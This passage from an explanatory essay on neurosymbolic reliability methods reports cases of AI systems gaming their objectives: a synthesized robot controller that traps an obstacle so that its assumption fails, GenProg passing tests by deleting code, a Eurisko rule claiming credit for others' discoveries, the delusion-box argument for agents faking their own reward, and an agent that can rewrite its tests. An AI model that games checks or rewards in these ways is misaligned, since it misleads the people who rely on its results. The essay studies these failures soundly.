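| Upper row | Robot's target | Free | Obstacle's target |
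| Lower row | Obstacle's target and starting cell | Free | Robot's target and starting cell |

The robot has to keep visiting both its targets forever. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle column. They can't occupy the same cell, and each moves at most one step at a time.

If the obstacle parked in the middle forever, the robot could never do its job. The designers therefore assume that the obstacle also keeps visiting both of *its* targets. If A is this assumption and G is the robot's goal, the specification is

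$$A \Rightarrow G$$

or "if A, then G". It is false only if A is true and G is false. In the intended solution, the robot waits for the obstacle to move out of the way, crosses to its other target, and later returns in the same way.

Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to slugs, an existing synthesis tool. In its solution, the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then moves into the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never return to that cell, so A is false and the specification is satisfied. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle and traps it. In both cases the robot stops visiting its own targets, which is not what the designers wanted.

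If the specification required "A and G" instead, no controller could guarantee it, because the robot can't force the obstacle to visit its targets.

Majumdar and colleagues instead require that the obstacle still be able to satisfy the assumption, whatever has happened so far. Their new algorithm enforces this and finds the intended solution. They also show that no change to A or G could express this requirement, because it concerns what could still happen and A and G concern only what actually happens.

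They compared the two algorithms on five mazes of different sizes, and the standard one produced a blocking strategy every time. The blocking controllers were also much simpler, with 10 states in the smallest maze compared with 46 for the new algorithm's solution, and 397 compared with 14,259 in a maze 63 cells wide. When the researchers let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, blocking became impossible, and the standard algorithm found strategies that performed the intended task.

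The fix is also incomplete. Suppose the obstacle is another robot that must return to the lower left to recharge before it can reach the upper right. Because the specification doesn't mention the battery, the new controller might keep open only a direct path to the upper right, which the obstacle can't use.

### Program repair by deletion

GenProg repairs software bugs automatically. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It then changes the program, gives priority to versions that pass more tests, and accepts a patch once all the tests pass. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects.

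In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the 414 patches behind this result. Only 110 of them produced the right output on the tests, and only 5 were correct. Those 5 patches fixed 2 of the 105 defects.

Of the 110 patches that produced the right test output, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, like removing a block of code or making a function stop early. This often worked because only one test used the faulty feature. If a safety check rejected a valid file, GenProg could pass the test by removing the check. One such patch, for the image library libtiff, reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

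The other 304 patches passed because the testing was faulty. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported that it had finished normally, not the image it produced. For PHP, a programming language, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A bad patch could therefore crash the script, and GenProg's software counted some crashes as passes. Of the 196 patches for PHP, 167 gave wrong output on at least one test.

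To see how much of GenProg's success came from deletion, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. GenProg's search is partly random, but Kali tries its patches in a fixed order, so a program doesn't need randomness to find wrong patches that pass the tests.

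The researchers also repaired the testing software, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The stronger tests stopped the gaming but didn't lead to correct repairs. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely produce a correct repair with the kinds of change available to it. Even so, a developer is better off with no patch than with one that introduces a security hole.

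### A rule that took the credit

Before Cyc, Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that invented and tested its own rules of thumb. Each rule had a "Worth" score of up to 1,000, based partly on how useful its discoveries were. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first rules the program created quickly reached 999. He couldn't explain the score at first. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

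In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) calls it a rule that "had learned how to cheat". Better tests wouldn't have been enough, because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the program to where the rules couldn't modify it.

Eurisko also found unusual but legitimate solutions. In 1981, Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Most players built about 20 lightly armoured ships with expensive weapons. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won easily. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. According to Johnson, they then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won a third time.

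The organisers may have felt that this defeated the purpose of their game, but Lenat wanted to win under the rules. He treated a high Worth score only as a sign that a rule was useful, so the rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries was gaming the score.

### Ideal agents and the delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider whether far better reasoning would prevent this kind of cheating. Their agents are mathematical ideals that no real computer could run. The agents consider every computable environment that fits their observations and always choose the action with the highest expected value. A fixed rule breaks ties, so their choices involve no randomness.

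Ring and Orseau give these agents access to a "delusion box", which can change an agent's observations before the agent receives them. One agent tries to maximise a reward between 0 and 1. This reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show it a reward of 1 every time.

The agent may be unsure whether the box exists. Let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that it does, and $r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries to use the box, its expected reward is at least $p$. If it doesn't, Ring and Orseau put the expected reward at no more than $pr + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box if

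$$p > pr + (1-p), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, a probability above two-thirds is enough.

Another agent has a goal, like reaching a certain place, and tries to achieve it as soon as possible. Each step of delay halves the value of success. But the agent judges success only by its observations, so it can use the box to produce observations that match the goal. If the real goal takes 10 steps and the fake observations take 3, the agent will use the box if the probability that it exists is above

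$$2^{3-10} = \frac{1}{128}$$

or about 0.8%.

A third agent, which tries to predict its observations, would use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment would not use the box constantly, because it would learn nothing about the outside world from fake observations.

Ring and Orseau label most of these results "arguments" rather than proofs, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. That paper proposes a way to avoid the problem. The agent would infer a model of its environment, then judge outcomes by the state of that model instead of its raw observations. Changing an observation would then not automatically raise its score.

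Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected reward. The proof would be about the reward as the program defines it, so if the box increases that reward, a valid proof could justify using it.

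### Is the specification to blame?

None of these examples required a logical mistake. The robot's strategy satisfies "if A, then G", and the ideal agent is right that the box will increase its reward. A defender of formal systems could therefore correctly blame the specification rather than the logic, and this distinction helps developers see what they need to fix.

But many language models that hack rewards are also exploiting faults in the specification. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to copy wrong answers because the verifier checked only the last two digits. If such faults don't count against symbolic programs, they shouldn't count against next-token prediction either, and the contrast that Cao and colleagues draw disappears.

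Still, a formal specification can prevent some kinds of gaming, because a proof can cover every input while tests cover only particular ones. Qi and colleagues note that specifications, where they are available, can let repair systems produce patches that are guaranteed correct. Such a guarantee covers only what the specification requires.

For some tasks, we can write down nearly everything that matters. Suppose we want a program that sorts lists of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output is in ascending order, a program can satisfy it by always returning an empty list. We can fix this by also requiring that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Any program that provably meets both requirements will sort every list correctly, although it could be too slow to use, since neither requirement limits its running time.

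## Logical constraints on a model's words, beliefs and actions

Cao and colleagues assume that a language model becomes more reliable when developers attach a formal layer to it. The simplest layers don't solve the user's problem. They only impose rules on the model, and developers can do this at several points:

- While the model writes, software can block tokens that would break a rule.
- During training, a penalty can make outputs that break a rule less likely.
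- After the model has answered several questions, a solver can change answers that conflict.
- Before an agent acts, a monitor can block actions that a rule forbids.

### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding usually uses a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings of symbols are well formed. For example, the grammar of JSON, a common format for structured data, accepts `{"city": "Ankara"}` but rejects the same text without its last brace.

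*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to make a model's output follow a grammar. Before each token, a program called a parser reads the text so far and lists every token that the grammar allows next. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and chooses a token as usual. Suppose a model's first token could be "Sure" (70%), "{" (20%) or "[" (10%), but the output must be JSON that starts with a brace or a bracket. The software sets "Sure" to zero, and the other two rise to 67% and 33%.

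The method needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, so in 2023 outside developers couldn't use it with OpenAI's models. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's own service now offers constrained decoding.

Dang and colleagues also point out a gap in the guarantee. A model could write one opening brace after another, and the parser would accept each one because the model could still close them all later. If the software then stops at its length limit, the text is invalid. Their solution is to block any token that would make it impossible to finish a valid text within the remaining length.

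A grammar checks only the form of an answer, so it can accept a false one. For example, `{"capital_of_Australia": "Sydney"}` is valid JSON, but the capital is Canberra. A badly chosen grammar can also force a mistake. In the puzzle about test scores, the clues don't determine whether Bob or Diana scored higher, so a grammar that accepts only "Bob" or "Diana" would rule out the right answer.

### How blocking changes what a model writes

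Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. If it continued freely, only 1% of the answers that start with A would fit the grammar, but all of those that start with B would. The parser allows both openings because each can lead to a valid answer, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time.

If the model writes 1,000 texts freely, about 900 open with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 open with B, and all of them are valid. A therefore opens 9 of the 109 valid texts, so its right share is about 8%. Token blocking instead pushes most answers into continuations that the model would hardly ever have written.

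Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the general formula for the correct probability of the next token $w_i$:

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) = \frac{P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\; c(w_{<i}, w_i)}{\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid w_{<i})\; c(w_{<i}, w')}$$

$P$ is the model's own probability, and $c$ is the chance that the text would turn out valid if the model continued freely after that token. For the opening A, the formula gives

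$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.083$$

Ordinary blocking treats any $c$ above zero as 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and calls $c$ the "survival probability".

The distortion can make a model fail at its task. When Park and colleagues asked the language model Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, it succeeded about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. All of the outputs satisfied this grammar, but only 30% ended in 1. If the model starts with 0, it can no longer follow the instruction, because the parser forces it to write four more zeros.

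### Correcting the distortion

Calculating $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually impractical. Kim and colleagues' method avoids this by sampling complete texts until one passes, but with a strict grammar it might take millions of attempts.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary blocking. After each sample, it lowers its estimates of $c$ to account for the probability the model gave to blocked tokens. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually become correct, but this can be slow. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for ordinary blocking. On another, where the estimates improved slowly, ASAp produced 69 correct samples and ordinary blocking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved about the same set of problems.

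Even exact estimates would only reproduce the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid texts. They help if the model tends to assign higher probability to correct answers, but they can't make up for knowledge it lacks.

More recent methods estimate $c$ with a simpler helper model. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model is simple enough that they can calculate the chance of a valid ending directly. Their software writes several texts in parallel, and after each token it copies the promising ones and drops the others. With the helper's estimates, it needed far fewer parallel texts to get close to the correct probabilities.

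In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small program to predict from the parser's state whether a text will end up valid. They train it on 1,000 texts that the model writes freely, recording the parser's state at every token. On 14 small grammars, the corrected probabilities were four to five times closer to the right ones than those from ordinary blocking, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The simpler version of the program took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for ordinary blocking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were more mixed, and ordinary blocking did best on one.

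*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts some distortion to reduce computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the blocking but trains the model with it in place, rewarding the complete text. The model can then learn to avoid valid openings that lead to bad answers, but the outcome also depends on how well the reward measures a good answer.

### Penalising violations in training

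Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced a penalty for breaking a logical rule. Suppose a network gives each of several statements a probability $p_i$ of being true, and $\alpha$ is a rule about them. The semantic loss is

$$L(\alpha, p) \propto -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\, x \models X_i} p_i \prod_{i:\, x \models \neg X_i} (1 - p_i)$$

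Each $x$ assigns true or false to every statement, and the sum covers only the assignments that satisfy the rule. The two products, multiplied together, give the probability of each $x$, treating the statements as independent. So the sum is the probability that the network's statements satisfy the rule, and the loss falls to zero as this probability approaches 1.

The rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" fails in only one case, when the daffodil is a flower and isn't mortal. If a model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" 0.6, the chance of a violation is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The loss is

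$$-\ln(1 - 0.36) \approx 0.45$$

Training can reduce this loss by raising the probability of "mortal" to 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.09, or by reducing the probability of "flower" to 0.2, which lowers it to 0.08. The second change gives a slightly lower loss even though the model now gets wrong a fact it previously got right, because the loss measures only whether the statements are consistent with each other.

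The formula depends only on which situations satisfy the rule, so two rules that mean the same thing always get the same loss. Some earlier methods translated "and", "or" and "if" into arithmetic one by one, so rewording a rule could change its loss.

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on image classifiers. With only 100 labelled pictures of handwritten digits, a simple network classified 78.5% of the test pictures correctly. Adding the rule that each unlabelled picture shows exactly one digit raised this to 98.4%. With a simpler penalty for undecided predictions instead, the network reached 96.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the logical formula.

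Language models are harder to train this way because each token depends on the ones before it, which usually makes the probability that a whole text obeys a rule too hard to compute. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) approximate this probability in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*. They sample one output and, for each position, compute how likely every alternative token would be if the rest of the output stayed the same. They then treat the positions as independent, which makes it practical to compute the probability that outputs close to the sample obey the rule.

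Ahmed and colleagues trained a small network that fills in Sudoku grids one cell at a time. Adding a training penalty for breaking the rules raised the share of puzzles it solved from 22.4% to 28.2%. Such a penalty makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, whereas constrained decoding could have blocked every repeated digit and a solver could have solved every puzzle.

### Training a model to follow rules about facts

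In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) avoid the approximation by training on yes-or-no answers. They ask a model questions like "Is an albatross a bird?" and use its probabilities of answering yes to compute the semantic loss. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs.

One of their untrained models, Llama 2 70B, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is *not* an organism. It also accepted that an albatross is a virus.

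For if–then rules, Calanzone and colleagues add the known truth value of the "if" part to the constraint. In the daffodil example, the model must then hold both that the daffodil is a flower and that it is mortal, so it can't reduce the loss by denying the flower. They trained the smaller Llama 2 7B with different sets of rules, and 1 is a perfect score in each column of the table:

| Rules used in training | Facts | If–then consistency | Negation consistency |
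|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| If–then | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The model trained only on if–then rules scored almost perfectly on facts and on those rules. But it gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation 99% of the time, far more often than before training. Adding a rule for negation, which the training had left out, fixed most of the problem but lowered the other scores somewhat.

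The training can also lead a model to apply a rule too broadly. Calanzone and colleagues expect a model that learns "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" to infer that a cockerel can fly. Such a model might also conclude that penguins can fly. They acknowledge that their method assumes correct rules, and that training on wrong ones can make a model less consistent.

### Changing answers that conflict

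Another approach leaves the model unchanged and edits its answers. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), an early draft of *BeliefBank* (2021), describes a system that stores a model's answers in a permanent memory. A solver flips stored answers that clash strongly with others. The system can also ask the model a question again, with related stored answers in the prompt.

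*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) presents a similar system called ConCoRD. It uses a second model to estimate which answers imply or contradict each other. A MaxSAT solver, which looks for a solution that violates the constraints as little as possible, then determines which answers to change.

Suppose a model accepts "a whale is a fish" with a confidence of 0.8 and "a whale is a mammal" with a confidence of 0.6, and the rule is that nothing is both. In a simple version of the method, the penalty for dropping an answer equals the model's confidence in it, and the solver chooses the smallest total penalty. It therefore drops "mammal". The remaining answers are consistent, but they include the false claim that a whale is a fish.

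More knowledge about whales could reverse the result. If the model also accepts "a whale produces milk" with a confidence of 0.7, and another rule is that only mammals produce milk, the solver must drop both "mammal" and "milk" to keep "fish", for a total penalty of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The penalty for dropping "fish" is still 0.8, so the solver drops it and keeps the two true answers. Repair therefore works best when a model's true beliefs support one another and its errors are isolated. If the model has several false beliefs that fit together, the solver may remove a true belief that conflicts with them.

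Repair seems to do more good than harm, at least on the simple facts in BeliefBank's dataset. Calanzone and colleagues report that ConCoRD raised the if–then consistency of Macaw, a question-answering model, from 0.83 to 0.91, and its factual score from 0.81 to 0.91. Their own training method reached 0.99 and 0.96. It requires training beforehand, but it answered the test questions faster because it doesn't call a solver.

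Calanzone and colleagues add that a solver guarantees consistency only among the answers it receives together. A system without permanent memory could reject "a whale is a mammal" in one call and accept it in the next, when a user asks only about mammals.

Developers can also ask the model to repair its own output. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) adds "contracts", which are conditions that a model's input and output must meet. A contract for a travel agent might require the return flight to be later than the outward one. If the output breaks a contract, the software sends the error message back to the model and lets it try again, up to a fixed number of times.

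If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 99.2% of the time. But a model that has misunderstood the task may well fail every time. The developer can then have the software return a safe default or the model's unverified output. Returning unverified output keeps the system running, but users can receive an answer that breaks the contract. Leoveanu-Condrei also warns that loose contracts "provide weak guarantees".

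### Shields and rules about time

An agent can make mistakes in its actions as well as its statements. A shield is a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect and blocks those that could lead to an unsafe state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described shields for reinforcement learning in 2018.

A shield often has to block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a robot must never fall down some stairs, and an icy slope leads to them. The robot can't stop once it is on the ice, so the shield has to block the step onto the slope. To do this, the shield needs a model of the environment that includes the ice.

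Developers can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use two rules for an agent that moves around a grid with bombs and goals:

$$G(\neg \text{bomb}) \qquad\qquad G(\neg \text{bomb}) \wedge F(\text{goal})$$

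$G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". The left rule requires the agent never to touch a bomb, and the right rule also requires it to reach a goal.

A program can turn each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events occur. For the rule on the right, the states could be "still going", "reached the goal" and "failed". Touching a bomb moves the automaton to "failed", where it stays. If the automaton is in "still going" when time runs out, the agent has broken the rule without touching a bomb.

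This is why shields work for "never touch a bomb" but not for "reach a goal". Touching a bomb takes a specific step, which a shield can block. If an agent wanders without reaching its goal, no single step makes it fail as long as it could still get there in time, so the shield has no step to block. Logicians call a "never" rule a safety property, and Ansarifard and colleagues note that shields can enforce only safety properties.

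They instead added both kinds of rule to the training of transformers that learn from recordings of earlier attempts. The penalty is similar to the semantic loss, with the automaton used to estimate the probability that a path obeys the rule. For one type of model, the results were:

| Rule used in training | Runs that avoided bombs | Runs that reached a goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | −1.345 |
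| Never touch a bomb | 100% | 50% | −1.435 |
| Never touch a bomb, and reach a goal | 100% | 100% | 0.870 |

With only the bomb rule, the agent always obeyed it but reached a goal only half the time. Its average reward was even lower than that of the agent that always hit a bomb, probably because every step slightly reduces the reward and the unsuccessful runs lasted longer. Including the goal in the rule solved the problem. However, these figures come from only a few training runs, and another type of model improved much less, obeying the full rule in 4.7% of runs, up from 1.8%.

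### What the rules leave out

A shield that works correctly can prevent an agent from breaking a rule even if the agent tries to. This is an advantage over written instructions, which some of the models in Roth and colleagues' tests ignored. But a rule covers only the actions its writers anticipated. For example, a shield that blocked only reading the solution and test files would still have let GLM-5.2 run them.

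Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model, write 25 continuations of each prompt. For 34% of prompts, an automated classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic. Setting the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swear words to zero reduced that share only to 28%, because a text can be abusive without using any of those words.

A training penalty can affect more than the listed words. Training GPT-2 on its own inoffensive texts lowered the rate to 14%, and adding a penalty for the listed words lowered it to 10%. The model may have learned to avoid abusive passages as well as the listed words. However, it could still produce those words, whereas the block made that impossible.

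Enforcing a rule also requires a program that can recognise when the rule applies. A program can easily tell whether a square in a grid contains a bomb, but a rule like "never delete a file that somebody still needs" is much harder to enforce. A shield could have prevented the deletion of the shared file in Gray Swan's tests only if it could tell that the file was in use.

Developers can block some harmful actions they didn't foresee by listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. For example, an agent that can change files only in its own folder can't delete another team's data. But the shield also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to list, and an agent can still misuse the actions it is allowed. A coding agent that may edit any file in its project folder can rewrite the tests if they are stored there.

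## Translating language into logic for a solver

A solver can also do the reasoning. A language model translates the text into formulas, and the solver derives what follows from them. The conclusion is reliable only if the translation is accurate.

### One refund rule, from sentence to verdict

Suppose an airline has this rule: "If a flight is at least five hours late and the passenger does not travel, the airline refunds the ticket." A model could translate it into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to:

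`(=> (and (>= hoursLate 5) (not travelled)) refund)`

The symbol `=>` means "if, then". Maya's flight is six hours late, so she stays at home, and a chatbot tells her that she will get a refund. To check this answer, the model translates her situation into `hoursLate = 6` and `not travelled`. The software adds `not refund`, the negation of the chatbot's answer. The solver returns "unsat", so the rule and the facts entail that Maya gets a refund.

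Now suppose the model had written `or` instead of `and`:

`(=> (or (>= hoursLate 5) (not travelled)) refund)`

Maya's verdict is the same, so her case doesn't reveal the mistake. But Omar overslept and missed a flight that left on time. Under the mistaken formula, not travelling is enough to get a refund, so the solver proves that he gets one too. Any other correct solver would confirm the proof, because it is valid and the error is in the formula.

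The correct formula isn't complete either. It covers only late flights, so in Omar's case it allows either "refund" or "not refund". Most readers would assume that the airline owes nothing unless a rule grants a refund, but someone has to write that assumption down.

### Early systems

*Logic-LM* (2023) divided the work in the same way. A language model wrote the problem in a symbolic language and a deterministic solver computed the answer, so the reasoning was "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct".

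LINC, also from 2023, translated problems into first-order logic for a theorem prover. It sampled several translations from one model and took a majority vote among the prover's results. A similar system, SatLM, had the model write constraints for a solver. An, Bayless and colleagues point out in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that these systems translate the background rules again with each new question. An expert therefore has no fixed set of rules to check in advance.

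### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

An and colleagues describe Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services tool that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. The tool translates the policy only once, into a set of variables and rules called a policy model. A language model works through the document in pieces, translating each statement, and the software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.

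Experts can then correct the policy model. The software uses fixed templates to translate its rules into English for them, so no language model can introduce an error at that step. The software also warns them about contradictory rules, and a solver generates test cases.

When the chatbot answers a question, the service translates the exchange three times with language models. Each translation consists of premises, like "the flight was six hours late", and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so two formulas that look different can still match. By default all three must agree, and otherwise the service reports that the text is ambiguous. If they agree, the solver checks them against the policy model. The main verdicts are:

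- Valid: the policy and the premises entail the conclusion.
- Invalid: the policy and the premises contradict the conclusion.
- Satisfiable: the conclusion could be true or false.
- Impossible: the premises contradict the policy.

The service first checks for contradictions and returns "impossible" if it finds one, because anything can be proved from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). In one real airline policy, an early sentence denies refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later one grants refunds to people who were denied boarding. The automatic translation made both rules absolute, so a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated had to both receive a refund and not receive one. The service showed the expert the two conflicting rules.

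An and colleagues also give an example where the solver finds a possibility that is easy to miss. A senior with \$35.40 wants to visit a park that charges \$37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a \$10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax:

$$(37.50 \times 0.6 + 10) \times 1.1 = 35.75$$

This is 35 cents too much, so a chatbot answers that the visitor can't afford it. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents that are each worth a dollar. Using them reduces the discount to 25%, so the fee before tax is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = \$38.125. The visitor can pay this with 15 credits, which cost \$9, and \$23.125 in cash:

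$$(9 + 23.125) \times 1.1 \approx 35.34$$

The service returned "satisfiable" and showed one scenario with credits and one without. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

### What "over 99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues use "soundness" for a measured rate, not in its logical sense:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

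They tested the service three times on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, which makes 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved 10 answers, so its soundness was 99.4%. A service that never approved anything would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards caution. They therefore also report how many valid answers each method approved:

| Method | Soundness | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Approvals that were right |
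|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| The same service with one translation | 98.4% | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 98.2% | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |

The service confirmed only 14.9% of valid answers. For a customer who has just seen a "valid" result, the last column matters more than soundness. About one in 18 of the service's approvals was wrong. The panel of language-model judges did only slightly worse on this measure and approved more than twice as many valid answers.

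An and colleagues argue that failing to confirm a valid answer does little harm, since the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the question to a person, while if a wrong answer is approved, the chatbot might promise someone an interest-free loan. That seems right for a bank, although a service that refers most correct answers to staff doesn't save much work. On human-vetted policies from six businesses, revising answers over three rounds of feedback raised the share approved from 9% to 46%.

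But revising an answer until it passes could also produce answers that fool the checker. The test included 14 questions that the documents can't answer. After up to ten revisions, the service approved an answer to one of them, compared with nine for the panel of judges and all 14 for a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge. This suggests that the solver-based check is harder to fool with repeated attempts, though 14 questions is a small sample.

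The policy models used for the table were unvetted machine translations. A mistake in a policy model would affect all three translations of an answer, so comparing those translations can't reveal it. For one airline's refund policy, An and colleagues spent several person-hours correcting the policy model. Approvals of valid answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and approvals of invalid answers fell from two to none out of 18. This sample is too small to show that vetting eliminates wrong approvals, since a service that approved 10% of invalid answers would still have a 15% chance of approving none of the 18. Also, only about a third of the test items were kept out of the vetting.

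Nearly all the authors work for Amazon Web Services, which sells the service. Their version of the test set isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation. The researchers made most of the faulty answers by mechanical edits, such as removing a condition, and acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

### Baggage fees and income tax

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) uses an answer-set program, a kind of logic program in which "not" can mean "no rule shows this". Such a program can include the assumption missing from Omar's case, that there is no refund unless a rule grants one.

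Claude Opus 4.7 translates each policy into a program once. For each question, another model fills in a form with facts like the route and the weight of each bag, without seeing the policy, and a solver called Clingo computes the result. Nair and colleagues compared this with putting the whole policy into the model's prompt. The table gives the share of exactly correct results for the largest and smallest of their four models, using the better prompt where they tried two:

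| Task | GPT-OSS-120B, prompt | GPT-OSS-120B, solver | Granite-4.1 8B, prompt | Granite-4.1 8B, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 10% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Basketball transactions | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace messages | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The solver made answers about baggage fees much more accurate, because one slip in a long calculation gives the wrong total. It also reduced the average text per question from 11,684 tokens to 1,175, because the model didn't have to read the policy. However, the solver-based system had help from Opus 4.7, while the prompted models had to interpret the rules themselves. Part of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model having read the policy.

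The solver didn't help with workplace messages. The rules there are simple, like a ban on working under the influence of drugs. The difficulty is in judging whether a message breaks them, which the language model has to do when it fills in the form. In one case, an internal reminder told staff that using vape pens before meetings was against the rules. Granite reacted to the mention of a banned substance, and the system wrongly classified the reminder as unsafe.

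Granite also made plain factual errors. It entered "U.S." as the route for a passenger flying from Wuhan to Portland. The solver applied the domestic fees, which was correct for that input, and returned \$2,249 instead of \$2,314.

The errors on the tax problems more likely came from the tax program that all four models shared than from misread facts. All four models scored 31% overall, and 58%, 28% and 7% at the three levels of difficulty. If misread facts were the main problem, the smallest model should have done worse. Nair and colleagues note that some of their translated policies have known gaps.

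Some translation choices have no clearly right answer. The baggage policy doesn't specify which bag travels free when a passenger has several of different weights, so the solver found two or three possible results for 94 of the 300 questions. Nair and colleagues had it choose the cheapest, which passengers would probably agree with but an airline might not.

### Contracts and unstated assumptions

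Legal text depends even more on what readers take for granted. *Know Your Limits*, by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, uses clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. The task is to decide whether a clause entails a second statement, contradicts it, or does neither.

Researchers relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset by strict logic, and 71 changed from "entailed" to "neither". In one example, a clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This doesn't entail that the recipient can't use the information for purposes not stated in the agreement, though it may seem to, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

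Wang and colleagues then compared three methods. A model classified the text directly, or translated it into formulas and classified those itself, or translated it and left the classification to the solver Z3:

| Model | Model classifies text | Model classifies formulas | Z3 classifies formulas | Translations Z3 couldn't use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
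| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

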